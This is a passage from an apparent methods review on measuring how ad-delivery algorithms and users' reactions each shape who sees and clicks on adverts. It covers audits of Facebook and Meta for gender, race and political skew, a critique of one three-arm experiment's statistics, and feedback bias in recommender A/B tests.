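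The drawback is lower precision. With the same total number of people, four equal arms make the standard error of the difference between any two about 41% larger than in a two-arm test. The interaction combines all four averages, so its standard error is twice that of the two-arm difference, and estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people. The fourth arm is also harder for an outsider to set up. An advertiser can put a phrase in the metadata and keep it off the screen, but can't easily show users a phrase while hiding it from a system that reads the screen.

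### Querying the system under both versions

Andrews and Didelez report that, according to Robins and Greenland, checking cross-world independence would take a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which everything returns to the way it was before the second treatment begins. That is rarely possible with patients, but the platform's owner can save the program's state, run the auction for a user with version B, record the decision, restore the state, and run it again with version A. The user sees nothing during these runs. The owner can then impose the decision made under B and show the user version A, which produces Y(A,S(B)) directly.

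Suppose the owner does this for 10,000 users.

| Whom the system would pick | Users | Clicks if they see version A |
|---|---|---|
| Under both versions | 300 | 18 |
| Only under A | 100 | 3 |
| Only under B | 100 | 9 |
| Under neither | 9,500 | 0, as they never see it |

Changing the routing from A to B while keeping content A removes 3 clicks and adds 9, so the natural indirect effect is 6 clicks. The 300 users whom the system picks under both versions see the same advert either way, so they don't contribute to the effect. In a three-arm test, chance differences in their clicks between arms would add noise to the estimate, but here the owner needs results only from the 200 users whose routing changes. The effect on purchases is a little harder to calculate because people may buy without seeing the advert, so the owner would have to withhold it from a random part of each group.

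Double querying also makes some supposedly untestable assumptions testable. The owner could show version A to a random sample of users, whatever the system would have chosen, and look up which of them it would have picked under B. If the users it would have picked click more than the rest of the sample, routing under B is related to the response to A, and cross-world independence is false. The owner can also check Condition 1 for individuals by feeding the system signal B twice, once with each version as the visible content, and seeing whether any user's routing changes. Chen and Lin's objection that nobody can verify such conditions is then much weaker. No query can establish Condition 2, because it concerns how people respond, but the owner can at least compare the two screens and confirm that the signal changed nothing on them. A program can even deal with the recanting witness by computing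 the relevance score under both versions and sending one score to the part that picks people and the other to the part that picks the position.

The argument holds best for a single decision. If the system chooses partly at random, one query gives only one draw, so the owner can no longer sort users into the four groups with certainty. This randomness doesn't bias the estimated average effect as long as the draws are unrelated to how people respond.

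A whole campaign is harder. Suppose version B would win so many auctions in the morning that its daily budget ran out at noon. If the campaign has been running version A, an evening query would show the system picking certain users under B, although a real B campaign would have had no money left to reach them. The owner would have to reconstruct the state the system would have reached after running B all day. That state depends on rivals' budgets and on clicks that never happened, so the owner has to model them. The claim that routing under both versions can be read from the program is therefore only partly true for a whole campaign, because some of the program's inputs depend on what people would have done.

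Outsiders can't save and restore a platform's state, but they can approximate a double query with duplicate accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit in which each invented persona has several accounts that follow the same rules of behaviour and differ in one thing the platform can see, such as age, gender or location. The audit varies a fact about the user rather than the advert, and the accounts' histories can diverge as the platform shows them different things. It can measure how a signal changes the routing, but measuring how a person would have responded to what the system chose requires real users.

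## Experiments that changed the system's signal and hid the change from users

Researchers outside Facebook can't query its auction, but they have run adverts in which the company's software received one thing and real users saw another. Most of these experiments measured who saw each advert, not who clicked on it. An ordinary two-arm test already captures the whole effect of routing on who sees an advert. Hiding the change from users answers the narrower question of whether the system sorts people by analysing the advert's content or by tracking how they react to it.

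### Invisible pictures

*Discrimination through optimization* first tested adverts with pictures that everyone could see. The researchers ran a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert with the same budget and didn't target either by gender. Facebook showed the first to an audience that was over 75% male and the second to one that was over 90% female. When the researchers removed the picture, headline and text, leaving only a link to a bodybuilding site or to the magazine Elle, the audiences were 48% and 40% male. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but the gap returned when they restored the picture.

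The gap appeared at the start of each campaign, before many people could have reacted. The researchers suspected that software was classifying the pictures. To test this, they chose five pictures likely to appeal mostly to men and five likely to appeal mostly to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The file still contained the picture, but Facebook placed it on a white background, so people saw a white square. The researchers confirmed this by sending the adverts to themselves. They couldn't make the copies fully transparent because Facebook treated all such files as the same image and refused them. They added five truly blank pictures and ran all 25 adverts at once with the same headline, text and link.

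Among users the researchers had selected through random phone numbers, the audience was 43% male for the masculine pictures and 39% male for the feminine ones. When the researchers opened the adverts to all adult users in the United States, the figures were 58% and 44%. In that second run, the difference between the invisible masculine and invisible feminine pictures was more than ten times its standard error, so the system was sorting users by something they couldn't see.

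The 25 adverts also include the three arms that Pal and Susarla proposed seven years later. For the masculine pictures, the adverts correspond to the arms as follows.

| Advert | System reads | People see |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Blank picture | White square |
| Invisible | Masculine picture | White square |
| Visible | Masculine picture | Masculine picture |

Comparing the first two rows gives the effect of the signal, while comparing the last two tests the condition that the shown content doesn't alter the routing. Visible and invisible versions reached audiences with statistically indistinguishable shares of men, and the same was true of the feminine pictures. This is direct evidence from a live platform for the condition, which the extra arm relies on.

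However, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the researchers compared the audiences only by gender. They also had to use Facebook's "Reach" objective, which aims to show an advert to as many people as possible. Under the "Traffic" objective, which looks for people likely to click, Facebook adjusted the pictures' contrast and made them visible again. So the experiment tested the condition where reactions probably matter least, because the picture on the screen has more opportunity to affect who sees the advert next when a campaign pursues clicks.

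Competition between the researchers' own adverts is unlikely to explain the result. In the phone-number version, the same user could be eligible for a masculine, a feminine and a blank picture, so the adverts could compete for the same viewer. When the audience was all US users, the adverts would have competed in the same auction far less often, yet the gap was larger. The researchers had expected a larger gap because a bigger audience gives the system more people to choose from.

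To test how quickly the system responds to a new picture, they also ran the original bodybuilding and cosmetics adverts for six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the gender mix of the two audiences had reversed. Men and women clicked at much the same rates before and after the swap, so clicks probably didn't cause the reversal. This is weaker evidence than the test with white squares, since people could see the new pictures and may have reacted in ways other than clicking. But it suggests that an extra arm wouldn't have to run for weeks before the routing reflected a new signal.

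### A different web page for Facebook's crawler

Much of the same team then hid a political signal from users in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). They ran three adverts that all showed an American flag and urged people to register to vote. Each advert linked to a different page on their own website. When Facebook's crawler, a program that fetches linked pages for review, visited one of these pages, the server sent it the code of Donald Trump's campaign site, Bernie Sanders's campaign site or a neutral voting site, depending on the page. Users who clicked any of the adverts landed on the same neutral page.

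The team aimed each advert at users Facebook had classified as liberal and at users it had classified as conservative. Facebook still delivered each advert more to the side that matched its hidden page. In a broad conservative audience, reaching the same number of people cost 1.5 times as much with the hidden Sanders page as with the hidden Trump page. In a broad liberal audience, it cost 1.2 times as much with the Trump page as with the Sanders page. An advertiser with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer people on the opposing side.

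Ali and colleagues argue that users' reactions can't explain the skew because everyone saw the same advert. The hidden page must therefore have started the skew, but it may not account for all of it. Once the system had sent one advert to more liberals, a different set of people was reacting to it, and their reactions could have widened the skew.

The experiment measures the effect of routing but not of content, because none of its adverts showed people the partisan version. It probably understates the routing effect of a real campaign advert, because the system received the neutral flag and text along with the partisan page.

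### Audits since 2021

Most later audits tried to isolate the platform's part by ruling out other explanations, without hiding anything from users. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) wanted to exclude the possibility that Facebook was simply matching jobs to qualified people, so they ran pairs of adverts for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women.

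Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a higher proportion of men in all three trials. Pairs for software engineers and sales staff gave similar results. LinkedIn showed no significant gap in eight of nine trials, and the gap in the ninth was barely significant. The Facebook gap shrank under the "Reach" objective, but it remained significant in at least two of three trials for each kind of job.

Both adverts in a pair faced the same competitors and had the same target audience. But users could see the companies' names, so the design can't separate Facebook's advance predictions from its response to what men and women did with the adverts. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) describes an experiment with the same limitation. A lumber-industry job advert reached an audience that was 55% Black when it pictured a Black man and 28% Black when it pictured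 a white man. Users could see who was in the picture, and the software had access to the picture too.

Another approach keeps the advert the same and changes how the system handles it. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) tested a Facebook tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook had also made a version that didn't use age or gender as inputs. The same advert reached a similarly skewed audience with either version, presumably because other facts about users correlate with age and gender.

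After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built a system that adjusts bids on housing adverts to bring the audience's mix of race and gender closer to that of the users eligible to see them. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran adverts for products such as hair care and golf twice, once normally and once falsely labelled as housing adverts. The picture and text stayed the same, so any difference between the two runs came from the platform's handling of the label.

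They ran 36 pairs of adverts, 18 to study race and 18 to study gender. Without the label, the audience's racial mix was more than 10 percentage points from the target in all 18 race pairs. With it, the gap was below 10 points in all 18 and below 5 in 15. The labelled adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more.

Imana and colleagues couldn't observe Meta's target, so they estimated it from the average audience of the labelled adverts, which partly guarantees that those adverts come out close to it. Still, the labelled adverts reached a similar mix of people whatever they promoted, unlike the unlabelled ones. The experiment measures the effect of a signal while the content shown to users stays fixed, but this signal changes the rule the system follows rather than what it infers from an advert's words or pictures.

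All these audits depend on knowing who saw the adverts. Facebook doesn't report race, so auditors build audiences from voter records or, without those, infer race from other data. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows how inferring race can hide a real skew. In one scenario, two adverts' audiences differed by 7 percentage points in their share of Black users, four times the standard error, but an auditor who relied on inferred race would have missed the difference.

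Two studies from 2026 examine real campaigns, where researchers have less control. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state agency whose Google Search adverts for small-business owners reached more men than women. They list three main sources of such skew: predicted relevance, competition for particular users, and differences in how often groups engage with adverts. They reduced the skew by setting separate advertising budgets for men, women and users whose gender Google doesn't know. The agency only wanted to change the result, so it didn't need to find out which source was responsible.

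Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, analysed about 110,000 adverts from the 2024 European elections, none of them aimed at one gender. After adjusting for content, competition, age targeting and country, they found that the "excess male share" (the male share minus the female share) was 6.2 points higher for adverts by populist parties. The male share was therefore about 3.1 points higher, not 6 as they state in their summary.

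That gap might come from the delivery algorithm, as Bär and colleagues suggest. It might also come from features of populist adverts that their measures of content missed, or from men engaging more with those parties. A regression can adjust only for what the researchers measured, and it can't show what the system would have done if it had classified a populist advert as moderate. An experiment that changed the system's signal and hid the change from users could show this.

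### A phrase aimed at women

Pal and Susarla set out to measure both routing and content in one live campaign on Meta. Their three adverts had the same picture. The first two also had the same generic text, and the third had the words "Women applicants encouraged" instead.

The campaign ran for seven days in the Facebook news feed, with about one showing per person. Pal and Susarla had Meta look for people likely to click. They ran the experiment at a high and a low bid, and the main results come from the high bid.

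| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the metadata | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrase on the screen | No | No | Yes |
| Impressions | 33,621 | 33,554 | 33,860 |
| Female impressions | 11,595 | 12,267 | 12,141 |
| Female share | 34.49% | 36.56% | 35.86% |

They estimated the effects with a regression, so the figures differ by a few hundredths of a point from those given by simple subtraction. They adjusted the p-values for the three comparisons.

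| Effect on female share | Estimate (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect (routing) | +2.07 | 1.84 | −1.5 to +5.7 | 0.484 |
| Direct (content) | −0.68 | 2.12 | −4.8 to +3.5 | 0.744 |
| Total | +1.39 | 2.19 | −2.9 to +5.7 | 0.707 |

Pal and Susarla report in the abstract that the algorithm raised the female share by 2.07 points, but they give no margin of error there. The data are compatible with the hidden phrase having anything from a small effect in the wrong direction, through no effect, to an effect more than twice as large as the estimate. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that none of the three effects is significant and that the sample is too small to establish a 2-point shift.

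Three other claims in the abstract are even weaker. One is that roughly three-quarters of the reallocation is algorithmic. This figure comes from dividing 2.07 by the sum of 2.07 and 0.68, ignoring the minus sign on 0.68. The two effects have opposite signs, so they aren't parts of a whole. As a share of the total effect, routing would account for 149% and content for −49%, but neither percentage means much because each effect could plausibly be positive or negative.

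According to the abstract, a two-arm test also understates the algorithm's effect by a factor of two, but the two numbers, 2.07 and 1.39, differ by a factor of 1.5. Female share is a delivery outcome, so 1.39 is itself the effect of routing under the full version B, and the two-arm test does not understate the effect on who saw that advert.

The third claim is that the two effects work in opposite directions. They have opposite signs whenever arm 2 has the highest or lowest female share of the three arms. If the phrase did nothing and the arms differed only by chance, this would happen two times in three, so opposite signs are what noise would usually produce.

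### How much more data the campaign needed

Pal and Susarla were right to use a standard error of 1.84 for the indirect effect, because the variance of the female share across time slots was 55 to 81 times what independent impressions would produce, depending on the arm. The ordinary formula, which assumes independence, would have given a standard error of 0.37. An experimenter who relied on it would have reported a highly significant result, with the estimate more than five standard errors from zero.

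The larger figure may still be too large or too small. If more women use Facebook in the evening, for instance, the female share rises in all three arms. Comparing the arms slot by slot would cancel such swings, but the regression doesn't do this, so it may exaggerate the uncertainty. The figure may instead be too small because a few early clicks may cause one arm's delivery to drift for days. With only one campaign per arm, that drift can't be distinguished from an effect of the phrase.

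If the standard error is right and the true effect is 2.07 points, an experiment of this size would find a significant result only about one time in five. Raising that chance to the customary 80% would take about six times as much data. More impressions in the same seven days might not be enough, because much of the variation is between time slots. The campaign would probably have to run for about six weeks, or in several copies at once.

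### Which people were in which arm

The three-arm design requires assigning people to the arms at random. Pal and Susarla say so when they describe the method, but their account of the Meta campaign doesn't explain how they met this requirement. It lists features the arms had in common, including a "shared auction pool across arms". This phrase has two possible readings, with very different consequences.

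On the harmless reading, they used Meta's own A/B testing tool, which Burtch and colleagues say randomly assigns each user to one group. If an advert from another group wins the auction for that user, Meta withholds it and shows the next-best advert. The test's adverts would then face the same outside competitors without taking viewers from one another.

The other reading is that the three adverts ran side by side, with every user eligible for all of them, so the adverts may have competed. Suppose an advert running alone would reach 35 women and 65 men without the hidden phrase, and 37 women and 63 men with it. If the two versions run together, the one with the phrase may win two women whom the other would have reached. The other advert's budget then goes to two more men, so its audience is 33% female. The experimenter sees a gap of 4 percentage points, although the phrase alone raises the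 female share by only 2.

Auditors have handled this problem differently. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ran each pair of adverts on the same audience to see which advert the system favoured for whom. For the housing label, Imana and colleagues used separate audiences so that identical adverts wouldn't bid against each other. Outside competition might then differ between the two, so they repeated each test on three audiences to compensate. Pal and Susarla report only totals by age, gender, day and time of day, so readers can't check who was eligible for which advert.

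It's also unclear whether Meta's system used the hidden phrase. The researchers don't name the metadata field that contained it, and the difference between arms 1 and 2 is too uncertain to show that the system responded, whereas it clearly responded to the white squares. The 2019 researchers also found that headline and text barely changed who saw an advert, although Meta's current systems may well make more use of words. If the system ignored the phrase in the metadata but used it when it appeared on the screen, comparing arms 1 and 2 would miss a routing effect that comparing arms 1 and 3 would include.

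### Ages, bids and clicks

Pal and Susarla also split the results by age and gender. The hidden phrase appeared to move impressions towards women aged 35 to 44 (+1.50 points) and away from men (−1.58) and women (−1.09) aged 65 and over. Showing the phrase on the screen appeared to move impressions back towards the older men (+1.92) and women (+1.42). They interpret this reversal as a sign that the visible phrase partly undid the algorithm's targeting.

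Chance explains most of the pattern. The arm 2 average is added in calculating one effect and subtracted in calculating the other, so an average that is high by chance raises the first effect and lowers the second. The two effects have opposite signs in 10 of the 12 groups, and noise alone would produce about 8 such groups. None of the 36 comparisons is significant after adjustment (smallest p = 0.33).

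The low-bid experiment was meant as a replication, but it produced only about 1,600 impressions. Its indirect effect was −0.83 points (standard error 8.20), and its direct effect was +4.08 points (standard error 7.82). Pal and Susarla reasonably suggest that a higher bid gives the algorithm more freedom to choose its audience, but the two experiments' indirect effects differ by only about a third of the standard error of that difference. The replication therefore neither supports nor contradicts the main result.

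Clicks suit this design better than female share does, but the campaign produced very few of them. The click rates were 0.071%, 0.098% and 0.086%, or roughly 24, 33 and 29 clicks. The estimated indirect effect was +0.027 percentage points (standard error 0.024), or nine clicks. The estimated direct effect was −0.010 percentage points (standard error 0.023).

They attribute about 1% of the indirect effect on clicks to the changed mix of ages and genders, and the other 99% to the algorithm's choice of individuals within each group. They conclude that audits by age and gender seriously underestimate the algorithm's targeting.

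The calculation can't support this conclusion. The female share rose by only 2 points, so even if women clicked twice as often as men, the change in mix would raise the click rate by only about 0.001 or 0.002 percentage points. Nearly all of any difference in clicks, even one due entirely to luck, would therefore fall into the 99%. Meta's system may well pick particular individuals within those groups, since it ranks adverts using far more than age and gender, but nine clicks are no evidence that it did so here.

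### The simulated auction

Before running the campaign, Pal and Susarla tested their method in the simulated auction, where the true direct effect was zero by design. Over 1,000 rounds, they estimated an indirect effect of +18.45 points on the female share, with a standard error of 0.20. The direct effect was indistinguishable from zero at each of three bid levels.

The indirect effect has an unusual source: random errors in the advertiser's predicted click rates for women in arms 2 and 3. The simulation matches each user with the 50 advertisers, out of 500, that have the highest predicted click rates for that user. Some upward errors therefore put the advert on the lists of women who wouldn't otherwise have been offered it. Its average number of wins per round rises from 657 to 972. The female shares imply that wins among women roughly double, from 283 to 598, while wins among men stay at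 about 374.

A phrase aimed at women would presumably raise women's predicted response rather than make the prediction less accurate. The live campaign also had a budget cap, so the total number of impressions hardly changed, and showing the ad to more women meant showing it to fewer men.

Pal and Susarla made the errors large so that the effect would be unmistakable. They calculate that errors about one-seventh as large would reproduce the 2.07 points from the live campaign, and propose using this kind of match to infer how noisy Meta's predictions are. But the live estimate is also compatible with zero, so someone using the same method could conclude that the phrase added no noise.

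A repeat of the experiment would probably benefit more from a stronger signal than from a longer campaign. With a standard error of 1.84, the Meta campaign had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 5 points. The gap between masculine and feminine pictures among all US users in 2019 was 14 points. An experimenter could first run several copies of the three arms with pictures like those, assign users at random, and check that the method detects a known routing effect. Without that check, an auditor could learn little about a phrase such as "Women applicants encouraged" from a result close to zero.

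## Systems that learn while the test is running

Over a week, the system makes thousands of routing decisions, and it can base later ones on how people responded to earlier ones. The argument for the extra arm, however, treats routing as a single decision made before anyone responds. A longer campaign or more striking adverts would make an experiment like Pal and Susarla's more precise, but would also give the system more reactions to learn from. The arms of a test can also affect one another, because they usually share a model, its training data and the auctions.

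### Clicks as both result and cause

In week 1 of a two-week campaign, the system picks an audience (S1), and some of those people click (Y1). The model uses those clicks to update its predictions and pick the week 2 audience (S2), which produces a second set of clicks (Y2). The version of the advert affects every step, because the signal influences both audiences and the shown content influences both sets of clicks.

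The treatment affects the week 1 clicks, which then change the next audience through the model. The week 1 clicks are also linked to the week 2 clicks for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a keen user tends to click in both weeks, and someone who has already applied for a job won't apply again. So Y1 is a confounder that the treatment has changed, like the category visits in Etsy's test, and sequential ignorability fails.

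Recording the clicks doesn't solve the problem here either, as *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* explains for a similar case in medicine. If the analyst ignores Y1, the system may seem to have caused week 2 clicks that came from keen users it had already identified. If the analyst compares only people with the same Y1, the comparison leaves out any effect the version had by changing Y1.

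The underlying problem is the recanting witness, a variable that would have to take two values at once. Finding m(A,B) requires showing people version B while keeping the routing as it would be under A. Their week 1 clicks would then be reactions to B, but the week 2 routing would have to follow from reactions to A.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out which effects can still be calculated under the assumptions of Pearl's causal model. In a campaign, ordinary data can give the effects on week 2 that bypass the earlier clicks, whether they come directly from the content or through the signal's influence on routing. The data can also give the total effect that passes through those clicks. But they can't show how much of this total comes from people behaving differently after clicking and how much comes from the model re-routing the advert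 because they clicked, which an auditor needs to know to separate the system from its users.

The problem remains even if the signal and the shown content are randomised separately. Robins and colleagues prove that their theory of separate components stays closely tied to natural effects unless there is a recanting witness. Andrews and Didelez add that, with such a confounder, separable effects no longer reflect the mediator alone. The extra arm still gives the effect of changing the signal, but it no longer measures routing's full contribution.

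### Two weeks in three arms

Suppose each arm of a test has 10,000 impressions a week for two weeks. With the old text, 2% of women and 1% of men click, in line with the model's predictions. The new text raises the rate among women to 3%. In arm 3, where people see the new text, the extra clicks from women raise the model's predictions for them, and women's share of the audience goes from 50% to 56%. In the other arms, clicks match the predictions and the audiences don't change.

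| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reads | A | B | B |
| People see | A | A | B |
| Women in week 1 | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Women in week 2 | 46% | 50% | 56% |
| Women on average | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| Clicks over both weeks | 292 | 300 | 412 |

The 3-point gap between arms 2 and 3 arose because the system showed the advert to 600 more women in week 2, so all 3 points came through routing. The three-arm formulas misclassify the gap as a direct effect of the content.

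The formulas also give the wrong effects on clicks. If the audiences of arm 3 had read the old text, they would have produced 150 clicks in week 1 and 156 in week 2, so m(B,A) is 306. Arm 2 produced only 300, because its audience never shifted. The experimenter therefore reports a routing effect of 8 clicks instead of 14. The reported content effect is also off by 6 clicks, at 112 instead of 106, but the error is much less noticeable because the effect is larger.

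Arm 2 could drift as well. If the phrase in the metadata had raised the predictions for women, and women then saw the old text and clicked no more than usual, the model would gradually lower those predictions. The audience in arm 2 would move back towards that of arm 1, and the experimenter would underestimate the effect of the signal.

Pal and Susarla suspect that something like this, which they call "dynamic contamination", happened in their own campaign, mainly because making the phrase visible seemed to undo the hidden phrase's targeting. Their suspicion is reasonable, since they had asked Meta to look for people likely to click, but chance alone tends to produce the same reversal. Arm 3 got about 29 clicks during the week, four fewer than arm 2, so the system had little to learn from unless it also used other reactions, such as how long people paused on the advert.

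Timing would be a better test. Feedback takes time to build up, so it should produce a gap between arms 2 and 3 that starts near zero and grows. If the system instead analysed the text on the screen, the gap should appear within hours. Pal and Susarla have daily counts, but their estimates pool the week, and daily estimates would be even noisier.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Stronger evidence that a brief change can alter later routing comes from another kind of platform. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video app that was trying to reduce late-night viewing. For about a week in spring 2022, the app raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once they had received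 one such video.

The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. Reminders reached 18.5% of the treated users and 2.3% of the controls. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, although the boost had changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user receives in a day. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The recommendations also changed. The share of games in treated users' feeds was about 3.9% larger than in the control group, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while the share of books was 2.4% smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system used reactions to the reminders to learn about tastes it had been underserving. A general increase in enthusiasm for the app is a less likely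 explanation, because live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, didn't change.

The increase in use is convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Celebrity entertainment gained only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than games, which is odd if the system had learned that users liked celebrity content. People who stay up later may also see more of whatever the app recommends at night. The experiment randomised only the boost, so it can't show how much of the lasting effect came from changes in users' habits and how much from changes in the model's recommendations.

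### When one arm changes another

The app trained its model on everyone's behaviour, so the treated users' reactions may also have changed what the controls saw. Luo and colleagues think this would make their estimates too low, though probably not by much, because only 10% of users were treated. Experiments normally assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome (the stable unit treatment value assumption), but a shared model can violate this.

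In Pal and Susarla's campaign, people saw the advert about once each, so a click could hardly affect whether the same person saw it again. Any feedback had to come from one person's click changing what another person was shown, which is a form of interference between people. Pal and Susarla advise experimenters who face such feedback to randomise whole groups or to model who is exposed to whom, but they don't mention doing either in their account of the Meta campaign.

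In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) study what happens when two algorithms in a test train on the same data. An algorithm that never tries new items can look good because the other algorithm tries them and adds the results to the shared data. They call this symbiosis bias. In their simplest model, where each algorithm's data help both equally, the test overestimates whichever algorithm generates less useful data.

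A simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items ran for 100 rounds, with ten new items becoming available each round. After ten rounds of random recommendations, it compared pairs of algorithms. In the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated by nearly a factor of ten how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations.

Brennan and colleagues also examined a real test that assigned whole countries to treatment or control on a large recommender system. Treated countries were shown recently published content more often. Viewing of recent content rose in control countries too, and more so in those whose viewing overlapped heavily with that of treated countries. Among treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if data from treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere, although the researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison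 isn't fully rigorous.

Test arms can interfere with each other without any learning if they compete for the same viewers. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, tested a new algorithm for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, the short-video service in China's largest messaging app. For eight days in 2024, they split about a million videos and their viewers into three separate markets. In the first, half the creators' videos used the new algorithm and half used the old one. In the second, all videos used the new algorithm, and in the third, all used the old one. Comparing the second and third markets gave a benchmark without competition between treated and untreated videos.

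In the mixed market, videos using the new algorithm received 56% of the showings instead of 50%. Their viewers also differed from those of the other videos by 7% to 9% on four characteristics that predict engagement. For one of the three outcomes, the usual comparison showed a significant improvement, while the benchmark showed a significant decline. Zhan and colleagues came close to the benchmark by modelling how the algorithm chooses among competing videos, but this required data on which videos had competed for each showing, which an outside advertiser doesn't have.

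A test on a small share of users can also fail to predict the effect of giving everyone the new version. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) defines this bias as the effect measured at a given treatment share minus the effect of a full launch. It reports that on the gaming platform Roblox, a new thumbnail design showed no significant effect in tests but a gain after launch, perhaps because creators had by then adapted their pictures to it. Changes to the ranking algorithm also showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. The paper gives no figures, and other things may have changed after the launches, so these cases illustrate the bias but don't show how large it is.

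Creators' reactions also matter in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026), which uses an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter showed some users' posts more often. Each extra like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend about 8.4 seconds more on the site over the following two weeks, and users also posted more. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that boosting everyone equally would leave the ranking unchanged, so the gap between boosted and unboosted users doesn't measure the effect of boosting everyone. The same could be true of a phrase aimed at women in job adverts. If it raised every employer's score among women equally, the ranking of their adverts wouldn't change.

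### What each remedy measures

Suppose the platform helps with the two-week test. The results then depend on how it trains the model.

| How the platform trains the model | Women in week 2, arm 2 | Women in week 2, arm 3 | Routing effect (clicks) | Content effect (clicks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy for each arm | 50% | 56% | 8 | 112 |
| One copy shared by arms 2 and 3 | 53% | 53% | 11 | 103 |
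| No updates during the test | 50% | 50% | 8 | 100 |
| Copy trained on arm 3 routes both | 56% | 56% | 14 | 106 |

Separate copies stop the arms from learning from each other. Brennan and colleagues found that this reduces symbiosis bias but can introduce a new bias, because each copy has less data and the shortage may affect one algorithm more than another. Zheng and Zhao consider the approach principled but often too expensive. Separate copies give the right total effect for each version running on its own, provided the smaller data sets are enough. But they don't give the right split, because the copy in arm 2 learns from reactions to the old text. Brennan and colleagues want a test to include an algorithm's feedback on itself and exclude only feedback between arms. That is sensible for a total effect, but feedback within an arm distorts the split.

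With a shared copy, the audiences of arms 2 and 3 match, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. The results are correct for a system that learns from a mixture in which half the adverts with the new signal show the old text, but no advertiser plans to run that campaign. The experimenter could detect the problem by changing the relative sizes of the two arms and checking whether the results change, much as Zheng and Zhao suggest comparing effects at different treatment shares.

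A frozen model satisfies the condition that the shown content doesn't alter the routing, as long as reactions can't affect delivery in some other way, such as by using up the budget. The comparison then measures how the model as it stood on the first day would treat the two versions. It leaves out the 12 extra clicks that come from learning in a full B campaign, along with the rise in the share of women that produces those clicks. An auditor who suspects that the system becomes more skewed as it learns would miss that change by freezing the model.

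Freezing the model is also different from turning optimisation off. In one round of the experiment in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, Meta didn't optimise the audience because the campaign ran too many adverts at once. Viewers gave 0.12 likes per view in that round, compared with 0.22 in the main experiment. The researchers took this as a sign that optimisation works. Such a round can help show how people respond to the adverts, but it removes most of the selection an auditor wants to measure.

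An outsider can't freeze Meta's model but can limit the analysis to the first hours or days of a campaign. When researchers swapped two adverts' pictures in 2019, the audiences changed within an hour, so a short test may be enough to capture the response to a signal. But using less data makes the estimate less precise. If days vary independently, using only one of Pal and Susarla's seven days would raise the standard error of their routing effect from 1.84 to about 4.9 points. Using only early data also doesn't avoid competition in the auction, which starts with the first impression.

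Donati and Song reduced the opportunity for feedback in another way. They gave each arm the same budget, launched all the adverts together, aimed for one impression per user, and asked the platform to optimise for reach instead of engagement. This design suits a study of how comments affect readers better than it suits an audit of delivery.

The bottom row of the table gives the natural effects for a full B campaign. The platform would train one copy of the model only on reactions in arm 3, then use that copy to route the adverts in arm 2 as well. People in arm 2 would see the old text, but the system would pick them based on reactions to the new one. Each person could see the advert only once, because otherwise the system would need data on how people in arm 2 would have reacted to a text they never saw. The platform would also have to stop the two arms from competing for viewers. Brennan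 and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and only a platform could set it up.

Assigning whole cities or countries to an arm is easier for outsiders, since an advertiser can target places. The algorithms keep all their training data, and the bias shrinks if people in one cluster have little influence on recommendations in another. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, clustering generally reduced bias less than separating the data did, and it made the estimates less precise. Clustering can bring a test closer to the effect of a full launch, but it doesn't stop feedback within an arm. People in the cities assigned to arm 3 still react to the new text, and the system still learns from them.

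Researchers can also measure a different effect. *Randomized interventional effects in semicompeting risks* (2024) explains that the random-draw effect is an option when confounders change over time. However, the random draw can remove the link between a person's earlier clicks and later routing, which is part of the feedback.

Defining effects period by period keeps that link. *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014), a study of HIV treatment, shows that when there are several periods, researchers can calculate the effect that enters through the mediator in one of them if they include everything that follows from it. For an advert, this could be the effect of the signal on the audience in week 1, plus all the later clicks and routing that result.

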